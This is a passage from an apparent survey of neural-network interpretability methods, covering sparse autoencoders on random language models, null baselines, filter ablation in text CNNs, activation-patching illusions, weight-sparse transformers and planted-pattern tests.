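- a control, which is the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of a token's vector each time the token occurs

In the control, *papers* gets a different vector every time, so no latent can respond to it consistently.

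Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version, layer by layer, and drew 100 latents at random from each autoencoder. They randomised only the language model and trained the autoencoders normally; freezing random parts of the autoencoder is a separate test. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters wrote a label for each latent. It was then given texts with some tokens marked, and predicted from the label whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The score was the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

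The control scored close to chance. The random models' scores were much closer to the trained model's than to the control's, and for the largest Pythia model the curves overlap. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstruct the activations were also broadly similar. These similarities remained when the autoencoders were trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, and when their size was changed. In one check, a very small autoencoder with four latents active at a time reconstructed the activations much worse than the usual autoencoders did, but its labels scored about as well. A good average label score therefore doesn't show that the autoencoder has captured most of what is in the activations.

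Part of the similarity may come from the AUC score. AUC was among the measures that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' extra-labels test, so it can give high scores to labels that are too broad. One latent from a fully random model responds to the token *Stark*, in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label, nouns for people or entities with authority over something, is both too broad and wrong.

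Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ, and looked for a measure that would show it. For each latent, they took the texts that activated it most and calculated what share $p_t$ of its total activation fell on each distinct token $t$. The entropy of these shares measures how widely the activation is spread:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

With base-2 logarithms, $H$ is 0 if all of a latent's activation falls on the token *papers*, and 3 if it is spread evenly over eight tokens.

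In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer as latents responded to a wider range of tokens. In the random models it stayed low. Most of the published examples from the random models are latents that respond to a single token, such as *trainers*, *papers* or *small*. One responds to the letters *lat* in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", a pattern that readers would not recognize as a concept. In contrast, a latent from the eighth layer of the trained model responds to *Development* and *Authority* in texts about economic development.

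High entropy is a sign of abstraction only when the latent also has a label that fits, since the control had the highest entropy and its latents meant nothing. In the random models, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had labels that predicted where they would activate. These latents are the most plausible products of training, but an average over all latents obscures them by including those that respond to a single token.

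Two earlier studies reached a different result. According to Heap and colleagues, Trenton Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from a random one. The first result fits the trend in Pythia, where random versions scored relatively poorly in the smallest models and the gap narrowed with size. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts needn't be rare in the way that the concepts behind particular words are. A knight fork is also a relation between several pieces, which a random network is unlikely to compute from the moves, though it can pass on a word such as *papers* that is already in the input.

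This points to the main defence of the labels found in random models, which is that they may describe something real. Suppose each token's vector $\mathbf{x}$ is a sum of a few directions from a large set, with $\mathbf{z}$ recording which are active and how strongly:

$$\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \text{noise} \quad\Rightarrow\quad W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W \cdot \text{noise}$$

Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few entries of $\mathbf{z}$ remain active. An autoencoder that recovers them describes the activations correctly. The structure it finds comes from language or the token vectors, and the random network preserves it.

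Heap and colleagues also considered whether random networks might create sparse structure. They generated artificial data from 512 directions in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time, and passed it through a small random network with two layers. Autoencoders could describe the output only slightly more sparsely than when the input was plain noise, although the two inputs differed widely. The random network makes its outputs look sparse whatever the input. Word vectors from GloVe also became easier to describe sparsely after a random network had transformed them. The labels are true of the input if networks preserve its structure, but some may correspond to nothing in the input if networks create the structure. Heap and colleagues found some support for both possibilities and leave open which matters more in language models.

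### The dead salmon and the choice of null

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were likely to pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the experiment with a BERT model whose weights are all random. It takes 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the model's token vectors for each sentence, and checks whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with the sentiment of the review. Several do at the usual 5% level. With 600 such checks, about 30 would pass by chance, and corrections for multiple testing should remove most or all of them. But a probe trained on the same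 activations also predicts sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences. Those corrections don't remove this result, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. A random network still produces different vectors for different words, and some words are more common in favourable reviews.

The remedy in the paper is a formal test. One computes some measure of success $T$ for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and then for $B$ networks with random weights. The p-value is

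$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $\hat{p}$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, just under 0.05.

An appendix applies the test to three kinds of probe, each time with 100 random networks. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT classified sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT's advantage did grow in the later layers. These results don't prove that BERT represents sentiment no better than a random network, because each probe learned from only 900 sentences, each represented by 768 numbers, and probes trained on so little data can easily miss a difference.

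For parts of speech, accuracy was highest in the middle layers, and only those layers were significantly better than the random networks. Much of the information is already in the token vectors, since many words are nearly always nouns or nearly always verbs.

The last experiment tested a well-known finding, that language models represent where places are. A probe predicted latitude and longitude from Pythia's representation of a place name. This time the random networks kept the trained token vectors. These vectors accounted for about 45% of the variation in location before the first layer, and 38% after passing through all the random layers. The trained layers slightly improved on the token vectors, and by the end the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The model does compute something about geography, but far less than a comparison with guessing suggests.

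That result depends on having left the token vectors in place. If they had been random too, the whole 45% would have counted as learned, which is also correct, because training produced the vectors. The two comparisons answer different questions. For a text CNN filter labelled "detects praise", the main possibilities are these:

| Comparison | What a better label for the trained filter would show |
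|---|---|
| Random word vectors, random filters | The label reflects more than the repetition of words. |
| Original pre-trained vectors, random filters | Training on the reviews added something to the general similarity of words. |
| Vectors adjusted to the task, random filters | The filters learned something that the vectors had not. |
| The same network trained on shuffled labels | The label depends on which reviews were favourable. |
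| Random mixtures of the trained filters | The concept belongs to this filter more than to arbitrary directions in the layer. |

Bau and colleagues' rotated image units are an example of the last comparison, and Adebayo and colleagues' memorising networks are an example of training on shuffled labels. The paper on dead salmons calls beating random networks a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may all do so. The test also takes little compute for a text CNN, because twenty sets of random filters need no training, and only the last layer has to be refitted if the test involves the network's predictions.

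## Switching units off or changing them

Filter A, in the first worked example, responded strongly to "very good" but had no influence on any verdict. A list of its top phrases would not have shown this lack of influence. To find out whether a network uses a unit, researchers change the unit, most simply by ablation, and watch the output.

### Removing a filter from a text CNN

In a one-layer text CNN, we can work out the effect of an ablation with a single multiplication. The total $z_k$ for class $k$, before softmax, is a weighted sum of the pooled scores, so setting filter $j$'s pooled score to zero takes away exactly that filter's term:

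$$z_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\, p_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta z_k = -W_{kj}\, p_j$$

Suppose filter C has a pooled score of 4 on a review, with weights of 0.5 for "favourable" and −0.25 for "unfavourable". Filter D has a pooled score of 3, with weights of −0.2 for "favourable" and 0.6 for "unfavourable". No constants are added to the class scores.

| | "Favourable" total | "Unfavourable" total | Probability of "favourable" |
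|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 1.4 | 0.8 | 65% |
| Without C | −0.6 | 1.8 | 8% |
| Without D | 2.0 | −1.0 | 95% |

The network uses both filters on this review, with C counting towards the favourable verdict and D against it. The effects of switching off several filters at once add up in the totals, which is not true in networks with more layers.

Even here, "removing" a filter means choosing a score to put in place of its own. Zero is the score C would have if no n-gram in the review scored above zero. Since max-pooling keeps the highest score in the review, a long review may never give C a score that low. If C's average pooled score over the data is 3, we could set C's score to 3 instead, and the probability would fall only to 46%. Zeroing measures how much the filter's score contributes, while using the average measures the effect of this review scoring above average. Jacovi and colleagues'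 threshold test used zero.

An average over many texts can also hide what a filter does. If a filter responds only to requests for a refund and 1% of reviews contain one, removing the filter can reverse the prediction on all of those reviews but lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### Two copies of one filter

Suppose we replace C with two identical copies, each with half of C's weights in the last layer. Both copies have a pooled score of 4, and $\tfrac{1}{2}W_{kC}\,p_C + \tfrac{1}{2}W_{kC}\,p_C = W_{kC}\,p_C$, so the new network gives the same output as the old one on every text. But removing one copy lowers the probability of "favourable" only to 29%, whereas removing C lowered it to 8%, because the effect on the difference between the totals is exactly half as large.

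With ten copies, removing any one leaves the probability at 57%, so the verdict is still "favourable". Someone who tested the copies one at a time and recorded only the verdicts would conclude that none of them matters, even though removing all ten reverses the verdict.

The two copies needn't have equal weights. If one has twice C's weights and the other has C's weights with the signs reversed, the sum is the same. Removing the reversed copy raises the probability to 97%, so this detector of praise looks like evidence against the product. The effect of removing a single filter therefore depends on how the network divides up a computation as well as on what it computes.

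Training is unlikely to produce exact copies of a filter, but near copies are common enough to matter. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that different units of an image network represented some features redundantly. Even after about 80% of the filters in its most important layers were removed, the network's performance could recover to within 4 percentage points of its original level. For a text CNN, a sensible precaution is to look for filters whose pooled scores rise and fall together and remove them as a group.

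### People switching off filters they distrust

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) lets people decide which parts of a text CNN to remove. If people can improve a network by removing the filters that look wrong to them, they must be learning something about what the filters do from what they see.

The networks had 30 filters, ten for each of three widths (two, three and four words), over fixed GloVe word vectors. For each filter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues drew a cloud of the n-grams that max-pooling had selected from the training texts, with higher-scoring n-grams in larger type. Ten crowd workers saw each cloud and said which class it suggested. If their answer disagreed with the class that the filter's weights supported, the filter was a candidate for removal. The removal itself used a mask $Q$ of ones and zeros:

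$$\mathbf{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ holds the pooled scores, $\mathbf{p}$ holds the class probabilities, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A column of zeros in $Q$ disconnects the corresponding filter. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then retrained the remaining weights of the last layer on the original training data. All their results are averages over three networks.

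The first experiment tested whether the workers had judged the filters well. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained the networks on very few texts (500 Yelp reviews, or 100 Amazon reviews from four product categories) so that some filters would be useful and others would not. They ranked the 30 filters by the workers' answers and disabled them in groups of ten. The table gives macro F1, the average of the classes' F1 scores.

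| Filters disabled | Yelp | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten best | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Ten middle | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten worst | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Best and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| Best and worst | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Middle and worst | 0.705 | 0.754 |

Removing ten filters that people rated highly lowered performance more than removing ten they rated poorly, on both datasets. Because the groups are the same size, the number of filters can't explain the difference. The small gain on Yelp from removing the low-rated ten is weak evidence of improvement, since results varied by about 0.04 across the three networks. On Amazon, removing the low-rated ten lowers performance by 0.008 when the other filters are intact and by 0.075 when the high-rated ten are already gone, so a filter may be dispensable only while other filters do the same job.

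The second experiment tried to reduce gender bias in networks that classified people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies, and in others that detected abusive posts. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues took the gap between a network's overall error rate and its error rate on texts that mention men, did the same for women, and added the two gaps. They calculated this separately for false positives and false negatives, with lower numbers meaning less bias.

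| Task and filters disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies: none | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies: crowd's choice | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies: any with gendered words | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abuse: none | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abuse: crowd's choice | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abuse: any with gendered words | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

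On the biographies, the crowd workers disabled about 11 filters and more than halved one of the two gaps. On the abusive posts, they disabled 12 and made the bias worse. Many filters responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" or "these girls are terrible", which combine a gendered word with one relevant to the task. Workers called these filters relevant, which was correct but didn't account for the gendered words. A single annotator then disabled every filter whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word. This reduced bias on both tasks, but it meant disabling 18 of the 30 filters in the abuse networks.

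This second policy is crude because it discards *surgical* along with *his*. A text CNN allows a finer edit because a filter's score is a sum of slot scores. One could give *his* and *her* the same slot score in every filter without changing the scores of other words.

The third experiment tested the networks on texts unlike their training data. In one task, networks trained on newsgroup messages had to tell Christian from atheist posts, and several filters had learned the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. The crowd disabled about 14 filters. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects. In the other task, networks trained on clothing reviews had to classify sentiment. The crowd disabled six filters, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which are common in positive reviews. Accuracy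 rose from 68.7% to 69.7% on music reviews and from 79.2% to 79.7% on reviews of mixed products.

### What the success of FIND shows

The first experiment is good evidence that people can learn something true about a text CNN filter from a cloud of its top n-grams. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also tried the method on a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions. There, removing the middle-ranked features did more harm than removing the best-ranked ones, so the method's success on text CNNs was not guaranteed.

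The other two experiments give weaker evidence that people identified the harmful filters. Neither compares people's choices with disabling the same number of filters at random. A network with 16 filters may generalize to new texts better than one with 30, whichever 14 are removed, because it has fewer ways to fit the peculiarities of its training data. In the newsgroup task, the names of the posters make it more likely that people's choices explain the improvement, but random removal would have settled the question with little extra work. It would also help to know whether automatically removing the filters with the smallest weights would have worked as well as the crowd's choices.

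Retraining the last layer also changes what the results mean. If we disable one of C's two copies and then retrain, the other copy can take over the full weight and nothing is lost. The test then measures whether the remaining filters can do the task without the missing one, not how much the original network depended on it. That is useful for building a better classifier, but it doesn't show whether "detects praise" describes how the original network classifies text.

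Even when the crowd workers were right, their answers were more about a filter's relevance than its meaning. A worker who sees *Keith* and *Schneider* in a word cloud knows that names are poor evidence of atheism. To judge this, the worker needs knowledge of the world and a roughly correct idea of what the filter responds to, but not a label that fits every phrase the filter scores highly.

### Whether selective units matter more

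If readable units do a network's work, removing them should hurt more than removing the rest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on image classifiers. They measured how much a unit favours one class:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activation on all the other classes. A unit that is active on only one class scores 1, and a unit that has the same average activation on every class scores 0.

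Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much this harmed the network's performance. In a small network for handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the harm from removing it (0.095). In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. On ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others. They concluded that a focus on selective units may be misplaced. They also found that networks trained on shuffled labels depended more on individual units than networks that had learned to generalize, so a unit's importance is not evidence that it represents a sensible concept.

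However, a unit can have a readable meaning without being highly selective for one class. Four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes are furry animals (cats, dogs, deer and horses). A perfect fur detector, with an activation of 1 on those four and 0 on the rest, has $\mu_{-\max} = 3/9$ and a selectivity of only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not examine selectivity for features other than classes.

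Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and looked at each class separately. They used AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

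The worst-hit of 365 classes will always show some damage, so these drops need a baseline. Zhou and colleagues provided one by randomly rotating the layer's axes and removing single directions in the rotated layer. This damaged individual classes less than removing real units did. They also removed units in groups, each time choosing the unit whose removal hurt a given class most. Removing ten such units lowered the class's accuracy by more than 40 points, while removing random units made almost no difference.

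They then tested whether a unit's response predicts its use. They trained a simple classifier on three copies of the network to predict which of the 365 classes would suffer most without a given unit, based on how well the unit matched the concepts of Network Dissection. On two other copies, the classifier was right for 39% of the units and wrong for the rest. This is far better than chance, and it is the best evidence here that a label based on a unit's response can help predict its use.

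The two studies agree about overall accuracy but differ over which measure matters. Damage to individual classes is more informative than overall accuracy for judging whether a label describes a unit's role, because switching off a bed detector should lower accuracy on bedrooms and hardly affect accuracy on waterfalls.

As Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful*, ablation also can't show whether a network needs selective units in the first place. It only shows what happens when a unit is removed from a network that was trained with it. They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity in all units. Penalising selectivity raised a ResNet18's accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet by over 2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 could lose 60% of its average selectivity with no drop in accuracy, and nearly all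 of it with a drop of about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

Leavitt and Morcos found that selectivity had also fallen in mixtures of units, which suggests that the penalised networks had not merely spread the same selective features over several units. So image networks can classify well without units selective for one class. This is compatible with the result about beds, because a network may rely on a bed detector if it has one but classify just as well without one if training discourages it.

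The evidence on text is thinner. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict text, and it became the best-known example of a readable unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it in 2019, and Leavitt and Morcos describe the effects on performance as equivocal in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). We should expect an unclear effect if a neuron indicates sentiment very well but the same information is available elsewhere in the network. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues, in which removing units that respond to linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. In image networks, they note, Amjad and colleagues found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed units in groups, although removing single units had suggested otherwise.

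### Backups and unnatural values

In deeper networks, later layers can respond to an ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions the "hydra effect", in which other pathways compensate for the missing part and the behaviour stays the same. A one-layer text CNN has no later layers that could do this, but max-pooling can hide the effect of deleting words. Suppose a review contains "truly superb" and "simply excellent", which score 6.0 and 5.8 on a filter. Deleting "truly superb" lowers the pooled score by only 0.2, because "simply excellent" takes its place. Testing the phrases one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters much. Deleting both, or removing the filter, would show their combined effect.

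An ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance by giving it a value it never normally has. Suppose a unit is 1 after a double quotation mark and −1 after a single one. Setting it to its average, 0, gives the layers above a value that neither mark produces. Any resulting error may come from the lost information or from the unfamiliar value. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero, so the choice of replacement value affects the results.

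A stricter method replaces the unit's value with one it had on a randomly chosen input. If the unit is irrelevant, this should not change the output. Such replacement is part of causal scrubbing, a test that Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. The other part checks the unit's label by swapping the unit's values between inputs that are equivalent under that label. If a unit supposedly signals only "this text contains praise", swapping its values between any two texts with praise should not change the output.

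### Patching a direction

Instead of removing a unit, researchers can give it the value it had on another input they choose, as Huang and colleagues did with years. This is called activation patching. Researchers can also patch a feature that several units share, by replacing only the part of the activations that lies along a chosen direction. They usually search for the direction that changes the output most. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, however, patching such a direction can create an illusion by activating a different pathway from the one the network normally uses. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this problem in 2023.

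For example, a classifier might have three filters. Filter P responds to praise, but its weight for "favourable" is 0. Filter Q has a weight of 4, but no real review activates it. Filter R responds to praise and has a weight of 2, so only R contributes to the "favourable" score on real reviews.

| | P | Q | R | "Favourable" total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 4 | 2 | |
| Good review | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
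| Bad review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad review, patched along P + Q | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 |

The patch uses the direction that mixes P and Q equally, $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The good review's component along $\mathbf{v}$ is $3/\sqrt{2}$ and the bad review's is 0, so patching adds $(3/\sqrt{2})\,\mathbf{v} = (1.5,\, 1.5,\, 0)$ to the bad review. Its total rises to 6, matching the good review's. Neither P nor Q contributes to the verdict on any real review, so this result wrongly suggests that the network stores its verdict on praise along $\mathbf{v}$. The patch works because it takes the difference in P between the two reviews and adds half of it to Q, where activity does affect the output. Patching P alone or Q alone does not change the total, which shows that the apparent success is an illusion.

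In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how the directions were trained and evaluated. The example above supports part of this. The direction that mixes P and R equally also includes a filter that the output ignores, but it correctly describes how the layer's activity differs between the two reviews. Patching along it turns the bad review's scores into (3, 0, 3), the good review's real scores. Including an ignored filter is therefore not a fault in itself. The P + Q patch is misleading because it gives Q a score of 1.5, which Q never has on real text. Researchers can check for this by comparing the patched activations with those that real inputs produce.

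### Transformers with very few weights

In most networks, each unit has so many connections that nobody can follow them. In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark, and searched each model for the smallest set of parts that could do each task.

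This search is a large-scale ablation. A learned mask selects which parts to keep, and every other part is fixed at its average value over the training data. At the same level of performance, the resulting circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

A circuit that works alone is sufficient for the task, but the model might normally use a second copy elsewhere. With two copies of filter C, for example, either might be nearly sufficient, but removing one would leave the other in place. Gao and colleagues therefore also removed only the circuit, leaving the rest of the model intact, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

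The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron is active after an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one. When the string ends, an attention head, which copies information from earlier positions to later ones, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to determine the matching closing mark. The neurons' labels therefore describe both what they respond to and how the model uses them.

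The most convincing test came from a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If this description is right, the model should fail on long nested lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer. For example, if the cut-off were 0.07, two open brackets in 20 tokens would average 0.10 and the model would correctly close both, but in 40 tokens they would average 0.05 and it would close only one. The complete model did fail on long nested lists. It also predicted two closing brackets for a simple list when a comment before the list contained stray opening brackets. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. Few labels for units have predicted errors that nobody had yet observed, which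 is much stronger evidence than fitting known examples.

This work has considerable limits. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks to interpret by hand because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some parts of the circuits do other things on other text. The circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, and in early experiments they performed much worse when the supposedly irrelevant parts were replaced with random real values than with averages. Where two layers did the same thing, the researchers sometimes removed one and scaled up the other. This is harmless for true duplicates, like the copies of C, but they warn that it can hide superposition. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

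Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test labels for single weights in these models over general text instead of chosen tasks. They remove a weight, collect the places where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions as short programs. They score each description by restoring the weight only where the description applies and measuring how much of the effect this recovers. For example, if removing the weight everywhere raises the model's prediction error from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it where the description applies lowers the error to 2.001, the description recovers 90% of the effect. A description passes if it applies to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where it applies recovers at least 75% of the effect, and restoring the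 weight only where it does not apply recovers at most 25%.

The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights with a passing description. The last column counts only weights that pass reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
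| Dense, Pythia with 70 million weights | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

About 12% of Pythia's weights appear to have a meaning when scored on the text that produced the descriptions, but almost none of these pass the strictest test. The best of 100 candidates will often fit one sample by luck, a problem that also affected Na and colleagues' choice of concepts.

The test's limits may explain part of the gap between sparse and dense models. Each weight in a dense model has a tiny effect, so its score is noisy and it seldom passes reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better among weights with effects of similar size, which suggests that noise isn't the whole explanation, but the dense models had very few weights with large effects to compare. Even in the sparse models, about three quarters of the weights with large effects had no short description that passed the test.

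## Tests in which the right answer is known beforehand

When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no description that passed for a weight, either the language model that wrote the candidate descriptions missed the right one, or no short description exists. We can't tell which, because nobody knows what those weights do. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the answer in advance. They plant a pattern in the training data, generate activations from features they chose themselves, or write a network's weights by hand. Then they check whether an explanation method finds what they put in.

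Tests with a known answer are the strongest kind because they compare the explanation with the truth rather than with a judge's opinion or another method's output. Failing such a test is usually more informative than passing it. A method that misses a simple pattern present in every example is unlikely to find a subtle one, but a method that passes may still fail on networks without planted patterns. People plant patterns they can name, and other networks may rely on different ones. A network can also learn a planted pattern in a different form from the one its designers intended.

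### Filters that read DNA

The CNNs most similar to text CNNs are those that biologists use to predict where proteins called transcription factors bind to DNA. Their filters slide over the letters A, C, G and T instead of words. Each transcription factor tends to bind to a short pattern of letters, called a motif, which biologists describe with a table that scores each letter at each position. A sequence's score is the sum of one number per position, so the table has the same form as a filter's slot scores. With only four letters, the table for a filter 19 letters wide has 76 numbers.

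Many biologists assumed that the filters in the first layer learn motifs. Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, tested this on 25,000 artificial sequences of 200 random letters. They planted one to five motifs in each sequence, chosen from the motifs of 12 transcription factors, and trained networks to predict which of the 12 were present. The networks had 30 filters in the first layer and 128 in the second, followed by one more layer before the output.

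After the first layer, these networks keep each filter's highest score within every block of neighbouring positions, rather than its highest score over the whole sequence. Koo and Eddy varied the size of these blocks and adjusted the pooling after the second layer so that the last layers always received the same number of inputs. To see what a filter had learned, they collected the stretches of test sequence that scored at least 70% of the filter's maximum and used software to compare the resulting pattern with a catalogue of known motifs.

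| Block size | AUC | Filters matching a planted motif | Filters matching any motif in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 0.7% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 12.7% | 45.3% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.0% | 88.7% |

The networks with block sizes of 1 and 25 were equally accurate. Over five training runs, about 1 in 150 filters matched a planted motif when the block size was 1, compared with about 147 in 150 when it was 25.

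Koo and Eddy explain this with an example in which one filter detects CAC, another detects GTG, and the network has to distinguish CACGTG, GTGCAC and a third pattern with three arbitrary letters between CAC and GTG. With small blocks, the second layer's input preserves the order and spacing of the parts, so the first layer needs to detect only the parts. With blocks of 20 letters, that input shows only that both parts occurred somewhere nearby, so the network can tell the patterns apart only if a first-layer filter detects a whole one. Once the network classifies accurately, training doesn't push filters that detect partial motifs to detect whole ones.

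They checked this explanation by preventing the second layer from assembling parts in other ways. In a network with blocks of 2, narrowing the second-layer filters to a single position raised the share of first-layer filters matching a planted motif from 0.7% to 75%. With overlapping blocks of 50 that started every two positions, the share was 89%. When the first-layer filters were only three letters wide, too short for most of the motifs, the AUC was 0.968 with blocks of 2 but 0.648 with blocks of 50.

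The network without pooling had also learned the motifs, since 85% of the filters in its second layer matched a planted one. Someone who examined only the first layer would have wrongly concluded that the network did not use the patterns biologists recognise.

The table also shows that naming units from a catalogue can give wrong names. With blocks of 4, 45% of the filters matched a known motif, but only 13% matched one that was in the data, so roughly seven in ten matches were with motifs that nobody had planted. On real DNA, a biologist would have had no easy way to tell these from the correct matches. Network Dissection carries a similar risk.

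Koo and Eddy then trained the networks on human DNA, using laboratory measurements of where the same transcription factors bind. They could count only matches with the known motifs for those factors, since nobody knows all the patterns that matter. The share of filters that matched was 2% without pooling and 75% with pooling in blocks of 25. The network without pooling was slightly more accurate this time, with an AUC of 0.918 compared with 0.903. Koo and Eddy suggest that a network can combine partial motifs into a wider range of patterns, which helps with natural DNA. In a 2021 follow-up, Koo and Matt Ploenzke found that replacing ReLU with an exponential function after the first layer also led filters to learn recognisable motifs.

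A one-layer text CNN pools over the entire text and can't assemble phrases from parts in a later layer, so if a phrase matters as a whole, a single filter has to detect all of it. This is a reason to expect text CNN filters to be more readable than the first-layer filters of a deeper network. The reason is weak, though, when single words are nearly enough for the task, as Libovický found for film reviews. A motif is also an unusually favourable target, because one table of position scores describes it completely. "Praise" covers thousands of differently worded phrases, and there may be no single table that separates them from everything else.

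Extra filters may also learn nothing recognisable. When Koo and Eddy increased the first layer from 30 filters to 120, the share matching a planted motif fell from 98% to 89%. They think filters that happen to start near a motif learn it first, which leaves too little error to train the others. They also warn that the number of filters that learn a motif is not a reliable measure of its importance.

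### Planted evidence in text

Researchers have mostly used planted text to test explanations of single predictions, not names for filters. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) shuffled the sentences of their test texts and joined them in groups of ten, making hybrid documents that mixed sentences from different classes. When the network classified a hybrid document as "Middle East politics", the explanation scored a hit if it gave the highest relevance to a word from a post on that subject.

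One of their networks was a text CNN with 150 filters and a single layer after pooling. The table gives its percentage of hits on Yelp reviews, which have two classes, and on newsgroup posts, which have 20.

| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 66 | 21 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 61 | 82 |
| Length of the gradient | 68 | 79 |
| Gradient × input, for the class total | 86 | 89 |
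| Gradient × input, for the class probability | 95 | 81 |
| LRP | 86 | 89 |
| LIMSSE, for the class probability | 94 | 90 |

LIMSSE, their own variant of LIME, fits a simple model to the network's output on 3,000 short stretches of the text. Picking a word at random does well on Yelp because about two thirds of the words in a hybrid review come from reviews of the class the network predicted.

For a text CNN with one layer after pooling, gradient × input for the class total gives the same attribution as Cheng and colleagues' method, except in how it treats constants. The hybrid documents therefore provide the systematic test that their method lacked.

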